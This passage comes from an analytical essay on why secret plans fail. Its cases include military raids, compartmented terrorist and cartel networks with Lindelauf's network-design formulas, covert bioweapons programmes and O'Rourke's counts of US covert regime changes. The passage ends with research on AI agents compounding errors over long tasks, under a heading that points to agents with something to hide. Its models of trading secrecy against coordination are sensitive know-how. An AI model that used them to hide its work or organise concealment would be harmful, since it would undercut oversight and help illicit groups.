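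The commandos continued on foot, killed bin Laden, and left about 40 minutes after they arrived, some of them in a reserve helicopter. The planners had added reserves after President Obama asked for a force that could fight its way out. Before the raid, the government had also asked a separate group of analysts to challenge the evidence that bin Laden lived in the house, but officials still disagreed about how likely this was. As at Son Tay, the planners could test their own part of the operation far better than they could check what they would find at the target.

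### Why these forces could rehearse

The Iran rescue force had somewhere private to practise, in the deserts of the western United States, so that does not explain the difference. It lacked a settled plan and a fixed date. The captors might have started killing hostages at any time, so from December onwards the force had to be ready to leave at short notice. It trained in overlapping programmes of two or three weeks each while the plan changed. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Holloway review reports that unreliable information about where the hostages were also delayed the mission. The other forces could choose more freely when to act, and each had a fixed objective, either a target it could copy or a canal.

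The Son Tay and Egyptian planners also let soldiers practise their tasks without telling them the purpose. A soldier can practise breaking into a building without knowing which country it is in, and an engineer can practise cutting through sand without knowing the date of the war. Most of the Son Tay raiders and Egyptian soldiers knew about as little of the real plan as the Russians near Kyiv did, but they had practised their tasks many times, whereas Russia's planners hid the task from their soldiers as well as the purpose.

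Planners can learn less from a private rehearsal the more their plan depends on what other people will do once they find out about it. A prison camp has a fixed layout, so planners can build an almost exact model of it, but nobody can build a model of how a country will react to an invasion.

| Operation | Planned length | Rehearsed as a whole? | Early trouble | Reserve or fallback | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
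| Son Tay, 1970 | One night | Yes | Helicopter at the wrong compound | Rehearsed alternative plan | Assault worked, but the camp was empty |
| Suez crossing, 1973 | About a day for the main crossing | Mostly in parts, many times | Mud delayed some bridges | Spare equipment and time | Crossing succeeded |
| Iran, 1980 | Two nights | No | Dust and three lost helicopters | Two spare helicopters | Abandoned on the first night |
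| Abbottabad, 2011 | One night | Yes | Helicopter crash | Reserve helicopters | Bin Laden killed |
| Kyiv, 2022 | Ten days, then an occupation | No | Resistance and blocked roads | None | Retreat after about five weeks |

The two longest and most complicated secret plans in the table failed and the shorter ones mostly worked, which is consistent with the prediction that the secrecy penalty grows with the number of steps. However, five famous operations are too few to establish this, and the shorter plans were also better rehearsed, so the effects of length and rehearsal can't be separated. The Suez crossing succeeded despite involving far more people and more dependent steps than the Iran rescue. The number of steps that nobody had practised together predicts these results better than the total number of steps does.

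None of the five operations has an open counterpart with the same planners and opponents, either, so they can't show how much secrecy hurt each one. The best evidence comes from smaller comparisons within a single operation, such as between the helicopter pilot who turned back in the dust and the crew that knew the dust would soon end.

The timing of the failures is also a problem, because the force in Iran lost its helicopters within the first few hours, on the way to the first meeting point. Errors built on one another during that flight, but the mission stopped before they could affect the drive through Tehran, the assault on the embassy or the escape. The reviewers for the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the rest of the plan was sound, but called any attempt to work out its chances of success essentially conjecture.

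## Clandestine organizations and the cost of compartmentation

The Son Tay raiders could practise together on a military base because soldiers are expected to be there. Members of a resistance group, a smuggling ring or a price-fixing cartel usually have to hide that they work together at all, often for years. Many such groups rely on compartmentation, which means telling each participant only what they need to know for their own part. This limits how much a captured member can reveal, but it also means that fewer people can notice a mistake.

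### Need-to-know rules, cells and go-betweens

Under a need-to-know rule, someone might buy vans for a group without learning what the vans are for. That person can't reveal the purpose if questioned, but also can't point out that the vans are too small for it. The planners of the Iran rescue lost a similar chance to catch mistakes when they kept the weather forecasters away from the pilots.

The physicist Richard Feynman recalled two problems the rule caused in the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb. Workers at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium unsafely because they did not know what it was for. The danger went unnoticed until a physicist visited from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory designing the bomb. At Los Alamos, a group of young technicians spent nine months on three long calculations without knowing their purpose. After Feynman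 got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. He credited the briefing, because the technicians then began inventing better methods, although practice must have helped too.

A cell is a small group whose members know each other. Jaspers (2019), in *Strong by concealment*, notes that members of terrorist cells typically don't know who belongs to the other cells or how the wider network fits together. Suppose twelve people form four cells of three. A captured member can then name two colleagues, and perhaps one outside contact, instead of eleven. But only 12 of the 66 possible pairs of members share a cell. If two people in different cells have contradictory information, only someone above them can notice, and only if both cells report it.

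The secret office move shows how easily this can go wrong. Say the manager uses one cell to order furniture and another to transfer the payroll. The furniture cell knows it has ordered 60 desks, and the payroll cell knows it pays 68 people. Both have followed their instructions, and neither has any reason to mention a number that looks normal.

A go-between carries messages between people who never meet, so that neither can identify the other. Each go-between adds delay and a chance of distortion. If a message passes through three of them and each has a 10% chance of garbling it, it arrives intact 73% of the time. A correction often takes a question and an answer, and both arrive intact only 53% of the time. If each of the four handovers in each direction takes a week, the answer comes eight weeks after the question. As in the drift model, a planner who treats such an old report as current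 can make an error worse.

Go-betweens who don't understand a message can't clear up ambiguities in it. Writing the message down prevents some distortion but creates evidence. Repeating it gives anyone watching more to detect, a problem the square-root law describes for simple channels.

### A model of covert networks

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, ask which pattern of contacts gives a covert group the best balance between communication and secrecy. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out their formulas. For a group of n members, the communication score is:

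I = n(n − 1) / (sum of the distances from every member to every other)

The distance between two members is the smallest number of links a message has to cross. If everyone is in direct contact with everyone else, I equals 1. The secrecy score is:

S = sum over all members of αᵢ × uᵢ

Here αᵢ is the probability that member i is the one the authorities catch, and uᵢ is the share of the group that stays hidden afterwards. The best network has the highest product, I × S.

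In one version of the model, the authorities are equally likely to catch any member, and they discover each of that member's contacts with probability p. If member i has dᵢ contacts, the expected fraction of the network that stays hidden after i is caught is uᵢ = (n − 1 − p × dᵢ)/n. In another version, the authorities are more likely to catch well-connected members, and catching a member exposes all of that member's contacts. The probability that member i is the one caught is then αᵢ = (dᵢ + 1)/(2m + n), where m is the total number of links.

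The table applies these formulas to ten people. In a star, nine members deal only with the one at the centre. In a ring, each member deals with two neighbours. The reinforced ring also links each member to the one opposite.

| Network of ten | Links | Communication (I) | I × S, equal risk, p = 0.2 | I × S, equal risk, p = 0.8 | I × S, risk rises with contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
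| Star | 9 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Reinforced ring | 15 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Fully connected | 45 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0 |

Lindelauf and colleagues show that when all members run the same risk, the best network is either fully connected or a star. For ten people, the two tie at p = 0.5. When a member's risk rises with their number of contacts, a fully connected group scores zero because one arrest exposes everyone, and the best networks are reinforced rings or wheels (rings with an added centre). A plain ring still does worse than a star because its messages travel so far.

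Longer distances make errors harder to correct. If every member who relays a message has a 10% chance of garbling it, a question and its answer both arrive intact about 85% of the time between two randomly chosen members of the star, and about 71% of the time in the ring. But the star depends on one person. Only the central member hears every report, so if that member misunderstands something, the other nine can't compare notes to find the mistake. With p = 1, catching the central member also exposes the whole group.

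The model counts only links, so it assumes that people understand the messages they receive and are willing to pass on bad news. It also treats all contacts as equally dangerous. In an extension applied to the 2002 Bali bombings, one contact is riskier than the rest, and the best network isolates the two people involved from the others as much as possible. If those two carry out the attack, the most dangerous part of the plan gets the least outside correction.

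*A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) models a leader who designs a network and hides in it from an adversary who can attack one member. The best design can leave some members with no contacts and arrange the rest in a ring or as a core with a periphery. The isolated members are safe, but nobody can tell them when the plan changes.

### Price-fixers, smugglers and hijackers

In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse, secretly fixed the prices of more than twenty product lines. The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) used archival records to reconstruct who had communicated with whom in three of these conspiracies: switchgear, transformers and turbines. According to the summary of their findings in OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, fixing turbine prices involved the most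 complicated decisions, while orders for switchgear and transformers were more routine.

According to the theory of efficient organization that Baker and Faulkner tested, lawful businesses work best when they decentralize complicated tasks and centralize routine ones. The conspiracies did the reverse. The turbine group was the most centralized because its difficult, ambiguous decisions required more central discussion. The other two had a looser, two-tier structure in which routine business could run without much attention from the top.

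The switchgear companies, for example, used a rota nicknamed the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was to bid low. A rota is an open-loop plan, and it lets the companies avoid many risky conversations as long as orders are similar. It would presumably have worked badly for turbines, because those orders were less alike.

Baker and Faulkner also examined who was found guilty. The strongest predictor was being central to a conspiracy, followed by taking part in a decentralized one. Middle managers and the turbine conspiracy's top executives were also at higher risk. Decentralization therefore did not protect the participants in court, possibly because it gave more of them first-hand knowledge to testify about. Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy* reports that the judge jailed seven executives, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million.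 These results are better evidence about exposure than about execution error, since a conviction doesn't show how often the conspirators set a price badly.

The criminologists Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit (2007) compared a Montreal drug-importing ring of about 110 people with the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Police had wiretapped the smugglers for two years, seizing shipments but holding off on arrests. The analyst Valdis Krebs had mapped the hijackers' network from news reports. The smugglers had a core of busy organizers, surrounded by other participants who insulated them. The hijackers had no such core and were linked through longer chains of contacts.

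Morselli and colleagues attribute the contrast to what they call time-to-task, which is how long a group can wait before it has to act. Smugglers favour efficiency because they want to be paid soon and often, while terrorists favour security because they can wait much longer for a single attack.

Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment mainly determines the structure of illegal networks, although complicated work forces people to communicate more. Morselli and colleagues argue that the structure depends on the group's aim. The two studies also differ on which structure is safer. The hijackers' dispersed network looks like a security measure, while the decentralized price-fixers were convicted more often. The studies disagree partly because they consider different outcomes. A dispersed network may be harder to discover but still provide more witnesses once it is discovered.

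Time-to-task, the interval between a group's actions, also affects how much the group can learn. A smuggler who brings in a shipment every month gets feedback from each one, while a group preparing a single attack may build on untested assumptions for years. The attack group therefore has fewer chances to learn from results, and it also communicates less.

Real groups relax compartmentation when they need to coordinate. By Krebs's count, the 19 hijackers were an average of 4.75 links apart through their long-standing ties. Six temporary contacts, made at meetings, cut this to 2.79. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* reports that the networks that attacked Madrid and five places in South East Asia also became denser as an attack approached, and did not seem to reorganize much for secrecy. Rearranging old relationships takes time that members would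 rather spend on the attack.

Cartels communicate a lot too. Jaspers studied the case files of 14 Dutch cartels that the competition authority fined between 2007 and 2012, and interviewed the officials who had handled them. Participants talked often and in detail, which made concealment harder. Jaspers attributes the cartels' survival less to isolation than to their place in ordinary business life, where competitors have many innocent reasons to meet. But Jaspers selected cases with plenty of documentary evidence, so the study probably missed quieter cartels. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, found relatively sparse contacts in a cartel of graphite-electrode makers and suggest that its designers may have limited communication for security.

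### Why leaders keep records

Communication also helps leaders control their own people. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that terrorist leaders have the same trouble as managers anywhere, because their subordinates don't always share their goals. A leader may want a few carefully chosen attacks that won't alienate supporters, while the fighters want more violence. Middlemen who handle money may keep some of it.

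A lawful employer can audit the accounts, ask for references or go to court. A terrorist leader can't use the courts, so he has to rely more on the group's own reports, receipts, membership lists and punishments. Shapiro's dilemma is that each of these gives the authorities something to intercept or seize. A leader who gives them up is safer from the police but has less control over whom the group attacks and where its money goes. Shapiro expects leaders to accept more exposure when they need tightly limited violence, and to loosen their control when government pressure rises.

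In 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, emailed a follower in Yemen to complain about his sloppy accounts. He asked why the follower had bought a new fax machine and what had happened to the two old ones. An American journalist found the correspondence on a looted computer bought in Kabul in 2001. Much of Shapiro's evidence comes from captured documents and memoirs, so groups that wrote little down are probably under-represented.

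Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) use a mathematical model to study a similar trade-off in *How to Organize Crime*. Spreading information through a criminal organization helps its members cooperate but makes them more vulnerable to the police. The model can account for both cells and hierarchies.

### Disloyalty and honest mistakes

Much of Shapiro's argument concerns disloyalty, which is not strictly compounding error. A driver who misreads an address is trying to do what the leader wants, so telling the driver about the mistake solves the problem. This doesn't work with a treasurer who steals, because the treasurer already knows what the leader wants and is deliberately doing something else.

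From a distance, though, a leader may be unable to tell whether money is missing because of theft or bad arithmetic, just as the companies in Mouraviev's model can't tell whether a partner is cheating or demand is weak. Receipts would settle the question, so a leader who destroys them to avoid exposure will catch fewer thieves and fewer honest mistakes.

Disloyalty can also start a chain of honest errors. If the treasurer hides a theft by reporting money that isn't there, the leader may plan the next three steps around that money, and the people carrying out those steps will fail despite doing what they were told.

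Harsh treatment of suspected traitors also makes people hide their mistakes, because they expect to be punished for failure. The earlier plan had 20 steps, with a 3% chance of error at each. If fear cuts the share of errors that get repaired from 80% to 40%, the plan's chance of success falls from 89% to 70%, even if everyone is loyal and nobody outside discovers anything.

### Covert weapons programmes

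In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that when a large organization does difficult scientific work in secret, the measures that prevent detection conflict with the conditions people need to create and share knowledge. She compares the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, drawing on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet scientists. Eden, Egert and colleagues review the book in *H-Diplo* (2016), and she replies.

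The Soviet bioweapons programme strictly limited what its staff knew about each other's work. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that it employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites and had four levels of clearance. New scientists were ordered not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. Those at the second level were told that the work was purely defensive, and learned otherwise only on reaching the third. Few people knew about all the work in their own institute. A scientist with a useful correction might therefore not have known that anyone needed it.

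Secrecy also made it harder to preserve know-how. Much scientific skill is never written down, and people learn it by working alongside someone who has it. The American and Soviet programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how in the same way when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

Error reporting was poor as well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that Soviet staff concentrated on following the correct procedures, and that some faked their results. A false success does more damage than a missing report, because other teams will build on it. Outside scientists might have exposed the faked results by failing to reproduce them, but a covert programme can't publish its work for them to check.

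It is hard to say how much of this came from secrecy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames rigid central planning, shortages and political interference for the Soviet problems. Smithson says workers throughout the Soviet economy falsified production records to meet unrealistic targets, so the faked results might well have occurred in an open programme too. Iraq chose staff for their loyalty to the ruling party and managed them through fear.

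In South Africa, the programme's leaders had almost complete freedom from political and military control. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the director used this freedom for personal gain, although a South African court acquitted him of fraud in 2002. If she is right, the programme's trouble was more like the problem of disloyal agents that Shapiro describes than like compounding error.

The American programme is a useful comparison because it ended before the international ban of 1972, and so never had to hide a treaty violation. It still disappointed the military. It had no unified management, was reorganized several times and was a low priority for its government. Poor coordination can evidently do a great deal of harm even in a legal programme.

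Comparing the Soviet programme before and after the ban comes closer to isolating the effect of secrecy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that the programme grew enormously after 1972 but failed to reach its main new objective in its last two decades. However, that objective was harder than earlier ones, and the programme was already inefficient before the ban. By her own account, it had achieved only about as much as the American programme by the 1960s, despite a 20-year head start.

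One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, complains that the book never clearly defines success, which makes it hard to judge how much any of the obstacles mattered. Another, the historian Alex Spelling, adds that whether the American and Soviet programmes achieved so little depends on how one measures achievement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that she does define a working weapon, though she concedes that she should not have put the definition in a footnote. By that definition, she counts the American and Soviet programmes as successes and the other three as failures.

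Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if its organization was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists somewhere to hide from Moscow's interference. In Iraq's smaller programme, nobody could get away from Saddam Hussein's inner circle. If he is right, compartmentation can keep a leader's bad ideas from spreading as well as a subordinate's good ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the security service and the Communist Party had representatives in every Soviet facility. She credits the programme's achievements to a few directors and politicians who overcame these constraints, and says that fragmentation kept their improvements from reaching the rest of the programme.

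The Manhattan Project shows that a secret programme can be large and successful. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, favoured strict compartmentation. But Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let his scientists discuss the whole design and held regular meetings where they could hear about each other's problems. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, credits him with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and connecting separate parts of the project.

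Los Alamos was remote and fenced, and censors read the mail, so people whose tasks depended on each other could talk freely inside one large compartment. Few clandestine groups could copy this, because they have no government to provide an isolated town. The arrangement also made spying easier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was spying for the Soviet Union, could learn much more about the bomb than his own work required.

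## How often covert efforts succeed

Well-chosen cases can support almost any view of how secret plans usually turn out. Los Alamos secretly built an atomic bomb, while Aum Shinrikyo secretly tried to make a working biological weapon and failed. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper based his claim that conspiracies rarely succeed on the general argument that actions in a society have effects nobody foresees. For example, someone looking for a house to buy helps push up house prices without wanting to.

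### Popper and his critics

Pigden (1995) replies in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* that plenty of conspiracies succeed. Every coup needs a conspiracy, and coups succeed often enough to matter. In 1688, English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to England, and King James II's leading officers arranged in advance to desert him. William became king, and the limits on royal power that followed have lasted. Pigden also points out that many steps of a conspiracy can work even if the whole fails. Lenin's party took power in Russia, although the state it built looked little like the one he had described. If later disappointments like this count as failure, almost no plan of any sort has ever succeeded.

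Galbraith (2022) argues in *Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper's Critique of the Conspiracy Theory* that Pigden misread Popper. On this reading, Popper was criticizing social scientists who explain events only by people's intentions, rather than criticizing people who suspect a particular plot. This defends Popper's view of social science, but it isn't evidence of how often plots fail.

Popper acknowledged that his reason for expecting covert plans to fail also applies to public ones. In August 1991, hardline communists tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev to save the Soviet Union, and their failed coup hastened its collapse. But Gorbachev's reforms, which he had pursued in public for six years, had also weakened the state he wanted to preserve.

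The argument applies to secret plans in particular only if secret planners find it harder to notice and correct for unforeseen effects. Popper comes close to saying this elsewhere in the same book. He recommends reforming society in small steps, so that people can spot mistakes and undo them. He also warns that even a well-meaning dictator struggles to learn what his measures have done, because a government that discourages criticism hears few complaints. But secrecy can prevent some unwanted effects. For example, a developer who buys a row of houses one at a time through agents raises prices less than one who announces the plan.

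### O'Rourke's count of regime changes

Machiavelli wrote that more princes had lost their lives and states to conspiracies than to open war. This could be true even if nearly all conspiracies failed, because there are so many of them. Calculating a success rate requires counting the failures too. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted successful and failed American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She used declassified documents and required at least three primary sources for each case.

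O'Rourke found 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones. An attempt was covert if the United States did not publicly acknowledge its role, and overt if it openly used military force. An attempt succeeded if US-backed forces came to power during the mission. By this definition, 25 covert attempts (39%) and 4 overt ones (67%, which she gives as 66%) succeeded.

The chance that any one plan worked was probably lower than 39%, because all efforts against one country over a period usually count as a single attempt. For example, three coup attempts in Guatemala in 1954 appear as one success. An effort also counts as a success regardless of what happened afterward, and about half of the governments that came to power through covert action later lost it to violence.

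Some cases could be counted as either successes or failures. In Lebanon, candidates with secret American support won the 1957 elections, but American troops had to land the next year to keep them in power. The book's table counts both the covert and the overt effort as successes, while the text lists Lebanon among the places where the United States used force after covert action had failed. Counting the covert effort as a failure would lower the covert success rate to 37.5%.

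### Why the gap proves little

Six overt attempts are too few for a reliable comparison. Of the 70 attempts overall, 29 succeeded. If covert and overt attempts were equally likely to succeed, four or more of those 29 successes would fall among the six overt attempts about 19% of the time (a one-sided p of 0.19 in Fisher's exact test). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%. O'Rourke also warns against reading too much into such a small sample.

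The two groups also used very different means. Every overt attempt involved military force, whereas the covert ones ranged from arming rebels to paying for election posters. Even the 1983 invasion of Grenada, one of the weakest countries in the world, cost about $322 million in 2015 dollars. Estimates for the covert campaign in Guatemala run from $27 million to $62 million, and the 1971 coup in Bolivia cost $2.4 million. One exception is the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, a covert operation that cost more than the Grenada invasion. Still, overt operations generally had larger forces and more preparation, according to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a scholarly discussion of the book.

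Secrecy caused part of this difference. As a covert operation grows, more people learn about it and the target is more likely to find out, so planners keep it small. This disadvantage of secrecy comes from having too few resources rather than from uncorrected mistakes.

Open efforts without military force would make a better comparison, but they don't count as overt attempts. Downes and O'Rourke describe a later example in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*. In 2019 the United States openly recognized an opposition leader as Venezuela's president and backed an uprising, which collapsed when the army refused to change sides. If the overt group included more efforts like this, its success rate might be much lower.

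Differences in the purpose of the missions explain less of the gap than one might expect. O'Rourke sorts them into three types, and her list of cases gives these results:

| Purpose | Covert successes | Overt successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overthrow a rival or break up its alliance | 3 of 23 (13%) | 0 of 2 |
| Keep a country from becoming a threat | 12 of 24 (50%) | 1 of 1 |
| Keep control of the Western Hemisphere | 10 of 17 (59%) | 3 of 3 |

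If the six overt missions had succeeded at the covert rates for their types, there would have been about 2.5 successes (42%) instead of 4. That rate is close to the overall covert rate of 39%. An exact test that allows for the three types gives a one-sided p of about 0.22. But the categories are broad, and leaders may have chosen easier targets for overt missions within each one.

### How leaders chose between secrecy and force

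O'Rourke found that leaders used overt force only when they expected a quick and decisive victory. This raises the overt success rate, so comparing it with the covert rate exaggerates the harm done by secrecy.

Leaders also accepted much worse odds for covert action, because it cost less and they expected to be able to deny it. Before the operation in Guatemala, the head of the CIA told President Eisenhower that the chance of success was about 20%. Eisenhower later said he found the low figure persuasive, and that an estimate of 90% would have made his decision much harder. The CIA director's notes from a meeting with President Nixon about Chile mention a chance of success of perhaps one in ten. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, adds that in both cases policymakers understood that an invasion would be more likely to work.

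Suppose leaders act openly only if they see at least a 60% chance of success, but act in secret whenever the chance is above 10%. If the chances are evenly spread between 0% and 100%, and secrecy doesn't affect them, open plans will succeed 80% of the time and secret ones 55%. The different thresholds alone produce a gap of 25 percentage points, close to the 28 in O'Rourke's data.

Other choices bias the estimate in the opposite direction. In 12 of 16 covert efforts to influence elections, the side with American support won. But the parties the United States backed in France, Italy and Japan were already ahead in the polls, so counting their wins raises the covert success rate even though they might have won without help. Four of the six overt missions followed covert efforts against the same country. If the United States sent troops mainly where subtler methods had not been enough, the overt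 missions were harder, which would make secrecy look less harmful than it was.

It is also unclear how secret the covert operations were. *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble, 2019) reviews O'Rourke's book alongside one by Austin Carson, another political scientist. According to Carson, rival governments usually know who is involved in a covert war, and the secrecy mainly affects the public. In more than 70% of the American interventions, someone at the time publicly accused the United States of meddling.

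Secrecy of this kind can still hinder an operation. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots had orders to speak only memorized Chinese words in combat. One veteran recalled that this worked until the first real fight. When the target already knows about a plan, its planners face the difficulties of secrecy with little of its protection. These cases probably lower the covert success rate below that of well-kept secrets.

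### Which plots enter the record

People tend to find out about a secret plan when it goes wrong. Pigden gives the example of Watergate, which became a scandal only after the plan had come unstuck. If failures come to light more often than successes, the recorded success rate is too low:

recorded rate = s × g / (s × g + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the true success rate, g is the share of successes that become known, and f is the share of failures that become known. If half of all plans succeed, and 40% of successes and 80% of failures become known, the recorded success rate is 33%.

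This is probably a small problem for O'Rourke's data. The CIA compiled internal histories of its operations, and former officials told her that her list was complete. It would take 53 hidden successes, and no hidden failures, to explain the whole gap in success rates between covert and overt missions. She suspects that any covert cases she missed were mostly small failures, which would put the true success rate below 39%. Historians of plots by private groups usually have no such archives, so their counts could be much further off.

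Secret plans that stay secret never enter the historical record, and successful ones may look like luck. After George II came to the British throne in 1727, he put off choosing his chief minister while Parliament was settling his income, and rival politicians bid for his favour by raising the sum. Pigden quotes Lord Hervey, a courtier, who could not tell whether the delay was a clever plan or an accident. If it was a plan, it worked, but it was hidden too well for historians to safely count it as a successful plot.

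Failed plots can also go unrecorded. Army officers who discuss a coup and then lose their nerve may leave no evidence, whereas a coup that installs a new government is public knowledge. Historical counts of coup plots therefore probably overstate how often they succeed. Counts of frauds and price-fixing may well understate it, because a successful scheme can stay hidden for good.

O'Rourke's list has 66 covert entries, but she marks two, in Syria and Grenada, as plans the United States dropped before carrying them out. Her total of 64 excludes these two. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 39% to 38%.

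### Evidence of uncorrected mistakes

O'Rourke describes how secrecy damaged the planning itself, which is more relevant to compounding error than the success rates are. To protect the president, planners used euphemisms, and the officials who passed on their orders sometimes changed the meaning. Only a few people reviewed each operation. The 40 Committee, a small group that was supposed to evaluate covert actions, approved more than forty of them in 1973 and 1974 without meeting in person. Several times, leaders dismissed objections to a plan from CIA analysts or diplomats in the target country.

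Leaders also lost feedback when the press revealed an American role. They sometimes ordered all activity in the country to stop immediately, which cut them off from the agents and informants they needed to understand events and respond.

These observations fit the claim about compounding error well, but they don't show how often such error caused failure. Much of the evidence comes from investigations of scandals and of failures such as the Bay of Pigs. Few people examine successful coups for faults in planning, so the same faults may have been common among the successes.

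Success also varied with the method. Of 35 efforts to support armed dissidents, 4 succeeded, compared with 9 of 13 coups and 12 of 16 election campaigns. A party's secret backers can follow opinion polls and election results, so they can learn from one campaign to the next. The first American effort in Italy lasted from 1947 to 1968 and counts as a success. This suggests a long secret campaign can work if its planners get regular public feedback.

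The dissidents also faced much stronger opponents, and exposure was a constant danger. A CIA officer who worked on such operations estimated that an anti-Soviet resistance cell of ten people had a 50% chance of containing an infiltrator or informer. If each member posed the same independent risk, that risk was about 7%, and a cell of twenty would have had a 75% chance of containing at least one. Many of these groups may have failed through exposure before their own mistakes could do much harm.

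### A comparison that could isolate execution error

To measure execution error, researchers would need to pair secret plans with open ones that had similar targets, opponents, money and staff. They should start with every plan that leaders seriously considered, including those they later dropped, and record how likely the planners thought success was. Matching plans on those estimates would reduce but not eliminate the bias from leaders taking worse gambles in secret, since planners may judge their chances less accurately when few people can question them.

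The researchers would then have to record why each plan failed and at which step. The right measure is the chance of an execution error at each step among the plans that reach it. Total counts of each cause would mislead them. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a secret plan has a 6% chance of exposure and a 4% chance of a fatal execution error. Out of 100 such plans, about 39 end in exposure and 26 in execution error. If open plans have a 3% chance of a fatal execution error per step, about 26 out of 100 fail that way too. The totals are about the same, even though secret plans are a third more likely to have a fatal execution error at each step, because exposure ends many of them before such an error can happen.

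Researchers could test the prediction about length by counting the dependent steps in each written plan, preferably without knowing its outcome, and checking whether the ratio of open plans' success rate to secret plans' success rate rises with the number of steps.

Such a study would need far more open plans than O'Rourke could find. Researchers would need about 50 open plans and 50 covert ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in her data, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether the gap grows with the number of steps would require many more. Businesses may be a better source than governments, since they carry out thousands of office moves, mergers and reorganizations, announcing some months ahead and keeping others secret until the last day.

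## How AI agents fail on long tasks, and what hiding adds

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task hundreds of times and see where it goes wrong, which historians can't do with a coup. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Most of the experiments involve agents with nothing to hide, so they show how errors build up over a long task and how well an agent repairs them without the added difficulty of secrecy.

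### Errors when the plan and the facts are supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the independent-step model, in which each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the task. They ask how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 50%, a model that gets 98% of steps right has a horizon of 34 steps. At 99% the horizon is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Improving from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task the model can finish, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Similarly, the open plan compared at the start, with 99% success per step, has a horizon of 69 steps, while the secret plan, with 97%, has a horizon of 23.

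The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never fixes a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by having a model keep a running total. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers give it one of the words, and it has to look up the number and add it to the total. The researchers supply both the plan (which word to look up next) and the knowledge (the list), so any mistakes are mistakes of execution.

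All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But for the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a faultless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual additions fell as the task went on, even when errors already in the total were ignored.

Accuracy could have fallen because the transcript was getting long, or because the models were reading their own mistakes. To find out, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they inserted more of them. The largest models almost completely overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of past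 mistakes.

The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because language models learn largely by predicting how a text is likely to continue. After a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Errors in the running total therefore compound in two ways. A wrong total persists, like an error in the drift model with a = 1, and self-conditioning makes new errors more frequent.

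Writing out their reasoning before each answer stopped Qwen3 models from self-conditioning. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Training that rewards correct answers may have weakened their habit of simply continuing the text. The record also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they started each sum afresh. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason in writing, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

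Written reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. These are 2025 models, and their scores are out of date. Adding numbers is an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one where agents shop on a simulated website.

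### From a constant hazard to a declining one

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the human.

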